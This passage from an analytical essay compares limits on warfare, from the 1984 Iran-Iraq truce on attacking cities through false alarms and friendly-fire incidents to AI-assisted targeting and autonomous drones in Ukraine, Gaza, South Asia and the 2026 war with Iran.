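Attacks soon resumed. On 9 June 1984 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, asked the presidents of Iran and Iraq to stop, and both agreed the next day. Under the terms in the United Nations' *Letter dated 14 June 1984 from the Secretary-General* (1984), the two sides would end "all deliberate military attacks by any means on purely civilian population centres" from 12 June. Two teams, each with three military officers and a UN official, would stand ready to inspect alleged breaches if the government concerned asked.

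The truce was possible partly because neither government had to give up its war aims or move any troops, and raids on towns had not shifted the front. Each could also resume its raids if the other broke its promise. In *Letter dated 10 June 1984 from the Permanent Representative*, Iran's ambassador, Rajaie Khorassani (1984), passed on a message from President Ali Khamenei that made Iran's restraint conditional on a complete end to Iraqi attacks on its cities.

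It also needed a mediator both sides would accept. Iran distrusted the UN Security Council, which had failed to condemn the Iraqi invasion. Pérez de Cuéllar got around this by dealing with the two governments himself, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN renews effort to end raging Iran-Iraq war*.

The weak point was the phrase "purely civilian". Iraq had asked for a ban on stationing troops in or near towns. Khamenei called this request an excuse to renew the attacks, in a message that Rajaie-Khorassani forwarded in *Letter dated 15 June 1984 from the Permanent Representative* (1984). Within days Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained in Al-Qaysi's *Letter dated 21 June 1984 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1984) that Iran was massing forces in Abadan and Khorramshahr under cover of the truce. A week later Iran's foreign minister listed eleven Iraqi violations,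 nine of them attacks on those two towns, in Rajaie Khorassani's *Letter dated 28 June 1984 from the Permanent Representative* (1984). Both ministers may have been right, because Abadan and Khorramshahr lay at the front and could hold soldiers as well as homes.

Most of these early incidents were small. Aziz's list included two salvoes of three shells each near Basra, the first of which wounded a man and a child. Neither government treated the incidents as a reason to resume large raids. In March 1985 the United Nations' *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (1985) credited the promises with saving "thousands of innocent lives". That figure came from a diplomat's plea to keep the truce rather than from a count, but the truce did prevent another round of mass raids for almost nine months.

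Inspection was slow and rare. Aziz said in June that Iran had refused to admit its team. United Nations records from then until late February 1985 list only three inspections, two by the team in Baghdad and one by the team in Tehran. In a letter that the United Nations circulated that February, Iraq disputed a report on Iranian villages, arguing that troops had been nearby and had had three or four days to leave before the inspectors came. The argument was convenient for Iraq, but it was also hard to disprove, because inspectors who arrive days after an attack can see the damage but cannot tell whether soldiers were there at the time.

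### From collapse to the missiles of 1988

On 5 March 1985 Iran shelled Basra, saying Iraq had bombed places inside Iran. In a message forwarded by Al-Qaysi (1985) in *Letter dated 6 March 1985 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, Aziz replied that the truce had never covered those places and that Iran had not asked the UN team to visit them. Each government could now present its attacks as reprisals. Later that month The Spectator (1985) reported that Iraq had bombed Tehran, Tabriz, Ahvaz and Dezful. Iran answered with missiles, including Scuds it had bought from Libya and fired at Baghdad.

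The truce's wording gave both sides a pretext to break it, but its terms also suited Iran better than Iraq. Iraq wanted to end the whole war, and bombing cities was one of its few ways to press Iran to negotiate. While Iraq held back, Iran could keep launching ground offensives, and it began a major one north of Basra in March. The truce required Iraq to give up its advantage in the air but let Iran keep using its advantage in infantry, so it was unlikely to last, however precisely the UN defined a civilian town.

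Two more rounds of attacks on cities followed in 1987. By 1988 Iraqi engineers had extended the range of their Scuds far enough to reach Tehran. Over 52 days from late February to April of that year, 118 missiles hit the city, killing 422 civilians and injuring 1,572. That is fewer than four deaths per missile, but many people fled, partly because they feared that later missiles would carry gas. Iraq fired 533 ballistic missiles at Iran over the whole war. The 414 that hit cities killed 2,312 civilians. The number of deaths from air raids is much less certain. One estimate for February 1984 alone is 4,700, which is higher than some totals for all five rounds.

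Iran accepted a ceasefire in July 1988. It was also losing ground at the front and clashing with the US Navy in the Gulf, so it is hard to tell how much Iraq's missiles contributed to the decision.

### Poison gas, used and confirmed

Iraq used gas throughout these years, mostly against Iranian soldiers. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General* (1984), Iran first complained to the UN about the gas on 3 November 1983. Iran Chamber Society's *Chemical Warfare In The Iran-Iraq War 1980-1988* recounts that UN specialists then confirmed a gas attack of 13 March 1984. The truce that June protected towns but not soldiers under gas attack. In April 1985 the Security Council's members condemned "renewed use" of chemical weapons, and in 1987 Iraq dropped gas on the Iranian town of Sardasht.

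The taboo on gas did not stop Iraq from using it against Iran, although "no gas" was as simple a rule as it had been in 1939 and outside experts could now confirm a breach. Iran could not retaliate on anything like the same scale, Iraq badly needed a way to stop massed infantry attacks, and foreign governments did little beyond condemning the use of gas.

### Retaliation, clarity and outsiders

| Limit | Could the other side retaliate? | Was the line clear? | Was there an outside monitor or mediator? | Result |
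|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bombing of China | Yes, with Soviet help | Yes, the Yalu | No | Held, with minor breaches |
| No burning of North Korean cities | Not alone, though its allies might | No, "military target" could stretch | No, the UN commanded one side | Failed after four months |
| No attacks on Iranian and Iraqi towns | Yes, but Iraq could do more | No, "purely civilian" was disputed | Yes, the UN did both | Held for almost nine months, with small breaches |
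| No gas against Iran | Hardly | Yes | Yes, UN specialists investigated | Failed |

The ability to retaliate comes closest to explaining these results, if it includes what a country's allies might do. But Iran and Iraq could both hit towns, and their truce still failed. A clear line helped at the Yalu, where crossing it risked a larger war, but the clear line against gas did not stop Iraq from using it, and Iraq faced few consequences.

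A third party mattered most where the limit on bombing was poorly defined. Britain and Germany had no neutral inspector to investigate the stray bombs that fell on London in 1940. Iran and Iraq could complain to the UN, and for months they sent it lists of violations instead of resuming mass raids. Truces that protect one class of target, as Russia and Ukraine later tried with energy sites, depend on such an alternative to firing back. Iran still had that alternative in March 1985, but it shelled Basra without first asking the UN inspectors to examine what Iraq had bombed.

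## False alarms, mistaken attacks and lost drones

Since the stray bombs of August 1940, armed forces have come to rely on computers for much of the work of detecting and identifying attacks, so a mistake may now begin with a wrong symbol on a screen. Five incidents between 1983 and 2022 are documented well enough to compare. In 1983, 1988 and 2003, people had minutes to decide whether they were under attack. In 2019 a government lost a drone, and in 2022 a government found a foreign missile on its soil. Each had to decide what the other side had intended.

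### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet early-warning satellites, when the computers reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, and relations with the United States were tense.

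Petrov reported a malfunction. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he did so mainly because he expected a US attack to be a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The broadcaster RFE/RL attributes the alarm to sunlight reflecting off cloud tops, which a computer program should have filtered out. Petrov's superiors praised him at first but later reprimanded him over paperwork. He believed the system's faults had embarrassed them.

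Petrov's main argument worked only because the error was small. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, describes a 1979 case in which American warning computers showed a major Soviet attack. Data from a training tape had entered the system just as a circuit failed at a ground station. An officer reasoning as Petrov did might have found the warning convincing, but radar and satellite data showed that no missiles were coming. Independent sensors are a more dependable check than an officer's idea of what a real attack would look like.

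Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate the danger, because Petrov could not launch anything and the leaders above him would also have seen that the radars had detected nothing. But they would have had only minutes to decide, with a duty officer telling them the attack was real. The United States did not know about the alarm, so the incident is not evidence of how an enemy reacts to one.

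### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship used Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and directs missiles at them. In a review included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter after an operator picked up a military identification signal. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had set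 the equipment to listen near Bandar Abbas and had to move the setting by hand to follow the airliner. One officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial flight.

The airliner was climbing, but one of Captain Will Rogers's crew began reporting that it was descending. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report, Rogers decided to fire. He had learned of the possible threat less than five minutes earlier, and the aircraft had not answered repeated radio warnings.

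Crowe thought neither mistake was critical, since an unidentified aircraft flying towards the ship during a gunfight would have looked threatening anyway. This conclusion suited the navy, but it is troubling because it implies that a crew that read its screens correctly might still have fired. Crowe nevertheless recommended displays that showed more clearly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Ding gives such design flaws more weight and traces them to procurement officials and contractors who consulted sailors too little and too late.

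Iran accused the United States of shooting down the airliner deliberately. The first American account had made matters worse by wrongly placing the aircraft outside its air corridor and describing it as descending. By August the United States had apologised and said it would offer compensation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Iran did not respond with a wider war, and two weeks after the shootdown it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. Some of its leaders may have mistaken the accident for a sign that the United States was about to join the war fully, which would have given an exhausted country another reason to stop fighting.

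### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

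The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the first shootdown. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait, and its automatic identification system had failed without its crew knowing. The Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles worldwide, not just the few Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew saw little of the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

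The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same skies. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones, and nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. The problem is worse in a nuclear warning centre, where every alarm so far has been false.

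Patriot crews could override the system but had little preparation for doing so. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers trained for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles had lost some of their skill at following aircraft. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on crew vigilance after the shootdowns, is quoted in Breaking Defense as concluding that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

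More scepticism would also have a downside. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia. Ding explains that the software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Engineers had already written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long.

The 2003 shootdowns are weak evidence about escalation because the victims were allies. British and American investigators shared evidence, including wreckage and witness statements. Enemies at war would rarely give each other such access.

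### The drone that Iran shot down in 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran announced the attack at once and said that the drone had entered its airspace, while the United States said that it had stayed over international waters. Although the attack was deliberate, President Donald Trump suggested that the order had come from somebody "loose and stupid", and added that a person on board would have made "a big difference".

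That evening American forces prepared to strike Iranian radars and missile batteries. Trump later said he had called off the attack ten minutes before it was due, after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of a drone. Officials gave differing accounts of those hours, so it is unclear how much the estimate affected his decision. The United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead.

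An Iranian commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that his forces had spared an American patrol aircraft flying near the drone with 35 people on board. If that is true, the drone's lack of a crew made Iran more willing to shoot, as well as making the United States less willing to retaliate. Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and within about a week the United States had killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's best-known general. A crowd had also attacked the American embassy in Baghdad that week, so the contractor's death was not the only difference between the two cases. Experiments on drone losses can better isolate the effect of a death.

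### India's stray missile

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile came down near Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It had no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile, but it spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace.

Pakistan announced the incident the next day. India did not admit until 11 March that it had fired the missile by accident, which it blamed on a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August, however, it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. Pakistan complained that India had not warned it promptly and called for a joint investigation, which never took place.

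Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India in return, but held back because India's launch looked like a mistake. A lone missile with no warhead and no obvious target is an unlikely way to start a war, and the border was fairly quiet at the time. In May 2025, when the two countries fought for four days, India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases, and a stray missile that week would have looked like part of the attack. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of the missiles India fired carried a nuclear warhead.

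### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and NATO fighters shot down several of them. Russia denied targeting Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course. The Polish government said the intrusion was deliberate, while Trump said it could have been a mistake. Nobody died, and NATO governments could send more aircraft to defend the alliance's eastern members, as they did, without agreeing on what Russia had intended.

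During the war with Iran in 2026, the known mistakes were again mostly between allies. On 2 March Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived and Kuwait acknowledged the error, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). CENTCOM attributed the losses to "air defenses", but people familiar with the case suspected a Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. If they are right, automation may have played little part. The danger of the opposite error, missing a real threat, gives defenders good reason to fire early. In the first days of the war, an Iranian drone got past American defences in Kuwait and killed six soldiers, according to MPR News' *Iranian drone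 that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026).

An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. Pavithran (2026), in *F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz in 'friendly fire' incident*, recounts how the explanations changed. Pentagon officials reportedly first considered an Iranian missile likely, and an Iranian news agency credited Iran's air defences before withdrawing the story. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, reported that two days after the loss the US military attributed it to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The Revolutionary Guards then claimed that the United States had hit its own jet on purpose. For two days, Washington had a plausible reason to punish Iran for an American mistake, though the pilot's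 survival probably made it easier to wait.

### Conditions that helped contain accidents

| Incident | Who had to judge, and how fast | Deaths | Admission | How the other side took it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Petrov, in minutes | None | None at the time | The United States did not know |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A ship's captain, in under five minutes | 290 | Same day, with false details | As deliberate |
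| Tornado, 2003 | A Patriot crew, in about a minute | 2 | Within a day | As an ally's accident |
| Global Hawk, 2019 | The US president, within a day | None | Iran announced it at once | As perhaps one officer's mistake |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Pakistan's leaders, with no fixed deadline | None | After two days | With suspicion, but no retaliation |

Extra time helps only if it brings new information. Another minute would probably have changed the Tornado's label on the Patriot screen, and a few more altitude readings might have shown the *Vincennes* crew that the airliner was climbing. Operators also need more than formal permission to disbelieve a system. Petrov and the Patriot crew could both reject what their computers showed, but the Patriot crew had learned to trust theirs, and Petrov's later treatment gave other Soviet officers little encouragement to follow his example.

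Promptly admitting an accident helps, but the opponent may not believe it. Iran did not believe the American explanation for shooting down an airliner in 1988, and Pakistan doubted India's explanation for a stray missile in 2022. Whether an opponent accepts that an attack was an accident seems to depend more on whether it wants a bigger war. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, Trump suggested that a stupid officer was responsible, much as Hitler guessed in May 1940 that somebody in Britain had lost his head. Both attacks were deliberate, but each leader had reasons at the time to avoid a larger fight.

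The absence of deaths probably encourages restraint mainly by limiting public pressure on leaders, but restraint is possible without it. Iran lost 290 people in 1988 and did not escalate, chiefly because it was in no position to. Its case is a poor basis for expecting restraint from a major power with large forces in reserve.

### Counting near misses

These cases cannot show how often accidents lead to war. People remember Petrov's alarm as a near miss because it ended well, while an accident that helped start a war might appear in the histories only as a pretext. Governments also keep false alarms secret, so nobody knows the total. Even a long record of false alarms without a war would not rule out a substantial risk from each one. If 30 serious false alarms had each carried an independent risk of nearly 10 per cent of causing a war, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance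 that none of them did.

Most of the machines in these incidents also followed fixed rules. Horowitz stresses that the 1983 alarm had nothing to do with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by programmers. Investigators could identify the filter that failed in the Soviet system and the overly broad missile criteria in Patriot. A system that has learned from data may have no single rule to find and correct, and its owners might need longer to explain an accident than the injured side is willing to wait. But such a system might also make fewer mistakes. A well-trained one could perhaps have told a descending Tornado from a missile, if its training data included friendly aircraft coming in to land with their identification systems off or broken.

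## Recent wars fought with AI targeting and autonomous drones

Since 2022, armed forces have used AI in combat in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, while India and Pakistan have attacked each other with hundreds of drones. AI has clearly helped armies kill faster within the limits they already observed, but it is much harder to establish whether it has helped escalate a war to new kinds of target or new countries.

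### Drones that finish the attack alone

Jamming is a major reason drones in Ukraine have become more autonomous. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio or through a fibre-optic cable, and a jammer can cut the radio link just before impact. Both armies therefore let software take over for the final approach, once the pilot has picked a target. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, adds that pilots have become prime targets, which gives each army another reason to use fewer of them. Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, describes Ukrainian operators who guide several drones at once towards the fighting and leave the strike to software, because Ukraine has thousands more drones than trained pilots.

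A person still chooses what to hit, so this kind of guidance mostly intensifies fighting at the front without crossing a limit. It also works less well than its promoters suggest. A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting detects less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

Both sides have tried giving drones more autonomy. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ukraine let the drones choose whom to attack. In July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as Ukraine's defence minister, said Ukraine was also testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-held Crimea.

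### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer reported in The New York Times that software had guided the drone. Nearly all later coverage is based on that article, including The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

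Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news site in exile, lists the reasons Ukrainian investigators gave for thinking the drone was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals, and drones of this type had cameras but no antennas. They each carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was unencrypted and held images of the terrain, along with code showing which objects the software had been trained to recognise.

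The missing antennas prove little, since a drone flying to preset coordinates doesn't need one. The computer isn't conclusive either. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) described a larger Russian drone that had the same module and a radio link that let an operator steer it from up to 150 kilometres away. The code is the best evidence, but the description of it comes from the Ukrainian side. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the module in them was its own, but the reporters published nothing about the wreckage of the drone that killed three people.

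Even by the Ukrainian account, people made a large part of the decision. Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where the software searched for a target, probably a propane tank. Under the Pentagon's definitions, lawyers could argue over whether the operators had already selected a "specific group" of targets. The drone also failed to reach the target it had selected because it could not steer around a building. People died because of that failure and because the operators had sent an explosive to a civilian site.

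Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Even if it was the first, the attack did not escalate the war. Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities for more than four years, and none of these accounts describes a Ukrainian reprisal specifically for this attack.

### Two long-range campaigns

Russia and Ukraine have also bombed each other far behind the front. On 10 October 2022, two days after an explosion on the bridge that links Russia to Crimea, Russia began a campaign of missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's power system. President Vladimir Putin called the first raid a response to the explosion. Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russian units had received their orders about a week before the raid. If so, Putin presented attacks already in preparation as a reprisal, much as German planners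 had meant to do in 1940.

By 2025 Russia was launching hundreds of drones at Ukraine on many nights. Most were Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself, and operators usually program them before launch to fly to fixed points. Some newer versions may find their own targets, according to a Ukrainian general cited in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. But the campaign grew mainly because factories made more drones.

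Ukraine could not match the scale of these raids. From early 2024 it focused its attacks on Russian oil refineries, which fund the war and supply the army with fuel.

Ukraine's most dangerous attack, judged by theories of escalation, came on 1 June 2025. Ukrainian agents had driven trucks hiding 117 small drones close to several Russian air bases, and the drones hit bombers that Russia uses to launch missiles at Ukraine but could also use to deliver nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Pilots controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone network, and the Ukrainian security service said that AI could take over if the signal failed. The attack was close to the case that worried Posen, in which a conventional attack damages an enemy's nuclear forces. Russia's published doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if an attack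 disrupts its ability to retaliate with them.

Russia replied with heavy conventional raids on Ukrainian cities, like those it was already carrying out. It still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so losing some bombers did not threaten its second-strike force. AI may have helped a few drones reach their targets, but Ukraine's leaders had spent more than a year planning the operation.

### The energy truce of March 2025

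For a few weeks, Russia and Ukraine tried to exempt energy infrastructure from attack. On 18 March 2025 Putin told President Trump that Russia would stop attacking it for 30 days, and Ukraine agreed to do the same. The White House first described a halt to attacks on "energy and infrastructure", which would have covered much more. A week later, after talks in Saudi Arabia, the Kremlin published a list of protected sites that included refineries, pipelines, power stations and dams. Russia counted the 30 days from 18 March and Ukraine from 25 March.

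The Kremlin also reserved the right to withdraw if Ukraine broke the terms. By mid-April each government had accused the other of dozens of breaches. No inspectors were available to examine the sites, whereas UN teams had been in Iran and Iraq in 1984. On 18 April Putin's spokesman said the month was over.

The truce still seems to have had some effect. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April that Russia was hitting energy sites less often but had turned to other civilian targets. The timing also helped, because winter was ending and attacks on Ukraine's heating and power would soon do less harm. Ukraine stepped up its attacks on refineries that summer, and in October Russia launched some of its heaviest strikes on Ukrainian gas production. In late January 2026, during severe cold, Trump announced that Putin had agreed to spare Kyiv for a week. Large raids on the power system resumed within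 days.

The truce was vague about its scope and starting date, nobody monitored it, and each side expected to gain from resuming its attacks. None of these problems depended on how the drones found their targets.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Two weeks later the two countries attacked each other with drones, in the first large exchange of this kind between nuclear-armed states.

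| Date | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Struck nine sites that it called militant camps | Said that it shot down five Indian aircraft |
| 8–9 May | Sent drones against air-defence radars, including one at Lahore | Sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night, by India's count |
| 10 May | Fired missiles at air bases, including Nur Khan near the capital | Attacked Indian bases with missiles and drones |

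India described its first strikes as "non-escalatory" and emphasised that it had hit no Pakistani military installation. India was offering a limit in Schelling's sense, and the limit held for about a day. India said it attacked the radars only because Pakistan had sent drones and missiles at Indian military sites overnight. Pakistan denied this, so the two governments dispute who first widened the fighting to military targets.

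After India lost aircraft on the first day, drones let each side respond without risking more pilots. They killed few people compared with the missiles and artillery, which supports the argument that a government can absorb drone attacks more easily than crewed ones. But the fighting escalated beyond drones, and within about two days both countries were firing missiles at air bases. The attacks on radars may have made India's missile strikes easier by weakening Pakistan's defences.

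India's drones included the Harop, an Israeli weapon that can home in on a radar by itself but lets an operator watch through its camera and call off the attack. Indian officers later credited AI software with helping to combine intelligence, and an automated network called Akashteer linked India's air-defence radars and guns. No public evidence suggests that any of these systems started an exchange on its own. The prime minister and the army chiefs chose and announced the targets in the table's first and last rows.

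Nur Khan air base is close to the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Losing the base could have looked like the start of an attack on the arsenal, whatever India intended. American officials, who had at first kept their distance, called both governments that night. On the afternoon of 10 May, the two armies' directors of military operations spoke on their hotline and agreed to stop firing. Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two armies had settled it directly and that Pakistan had asked first. Both governments could tell their citizens that they had won.

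### Scale in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 shows how fast software can supply targets against an enemy that cannot respond in kind. A system called the Gospel proposes buildings to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli armed forces, said it once produced 100 targets in a day, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 in a year. A second system, Lavender, rated people. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, cites reports that Lavender listed some 37,000 people as possible targets, and that officers accepted many civilian deaths in a strike on one senior militant.

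Some officers told journalists that they spent about 20 seconds on each name. The army denies that AI identifies militants and calls Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. Arquilla attributes the killing of tens of thousands of civilians in Gaza partly to officers who deferred to the software. Commanders also set the number of civilian deaths they would accept, and software that found targets quickly let them apply that decision on a far larger scale. Because Hamas could do little more than it was already doing, the war in Gaza provides almost no evidence of how two well-armed states would react to each other.

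### Maven and the first day in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. They struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

In the war on Iran, American planners used the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons, according to senior officials cited by Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to pick out objects in drone video. The software company Palantir later built it into a platform that combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other data, and that is used at every stage from the first sighting of a target to the order to fire. Work that once took hours or days now takes minutes, according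 to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models such as Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The US government also said in a lawsuit over a data centre that it had used Grok, another language model, to enable strikes on Iran, according to Akram-Boshar's *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (2026).

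It is uncertain how closely people checked these targets. Arquilla divides the day by an average of about 500 strikes and gets just under three minutes for each. That figure is right only if one team checked the targets one after another. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost an hour per target, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war. The Pentagon has not said how many people did the checking. Manson claims, more cautiously, that the work behind each approval now moves so fast that people are becoming less able to cross-check it.

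American and Israeli forces hit about 430 targets a day over the first month, less than a tenth of the number Maven could reportedly process. This suggests that finding targets did not limit the campaign. Aircraft, munitions and political choices must have limited its pace for much of that time.

### The school at Minab

On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Arquilla reports 150 deaths and O'Connor 156. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iranian state television's website PressTV, reports 168, and Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) reports at least 175. The counts of children killed are closer, at 120 in O'Connor and 123 in IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

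The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards compound. According to an essay on the website of Palestina Komitee, a Dutch solidarity group, satellite images show that it had been separated from the compound and converted into a school by 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's database still listed it as military. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main database. A Chinese account of the American coverage, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that some officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it.

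IBTimes UK blamed AI in its headline and Semafor blamed people, though both described much the same facts. The unreleased review reportedly found outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and too much reliance on Maven. Nobody has suggested that software invented the target. Crootof points to American strikes that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, neither of which required Maven. A planner working slowly from the same database might also have approved the strike on the school.

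The officers' expectation is still a clear example of automation bias, because they relied on the software for a check that its maker says it was never meant to perform. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven recognised objects with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Better recognition would not have saved the school, because the building was listed as a military one.

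Much of this account comes from officials speaking anonymously. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called for the findings in July. The Pentagon had still not published them by late November. Moffett reports that a UN fact-finding mission thought the strike was probably a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

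### How the war spread and where it has stopped

Iran retaliated against the opening attack by firing missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and several Gulf states. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's oil. Fighting resumed between Israel and Hezbollah in Lebanon, and on 28 March the Houthis in Yemen joined the war. By then the United States had begun an air campaign to reopen the strait.

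Iran retaliated so quickly that it is impossible to tell whether the deaths at Minab made its response harsher. The killing of its leader and hundreds of strikes on its territory were enough reason for it to retaliate.

In early April Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants and bridges unless it reopened the strait. On 7 April he agreed to a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan had mediated. Pakistan's prime minister said the ceasefire covered Lebanon, but Israel and the United States denied this. Hours later Israel bombed Lebanon more heavily than at any time since the war began. Iran was reportedly about to retaliate when Pakistani diplomats persuaded it to wait.

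The ceasefire survived many breaches, an American naval blockade and a round of American strikes in May. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June, but large exchanges of fire resumed on 8 July. In late November, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described continuing strikes that were less intense than in the first weeks, while the Houthis were attacking Saudi oil and transport facilities. Nobody has used nuclear weapons, and neither Russia nor China has entered the fighting. Both limits may have held more because of what those governments want than because of any bargain with Washington.

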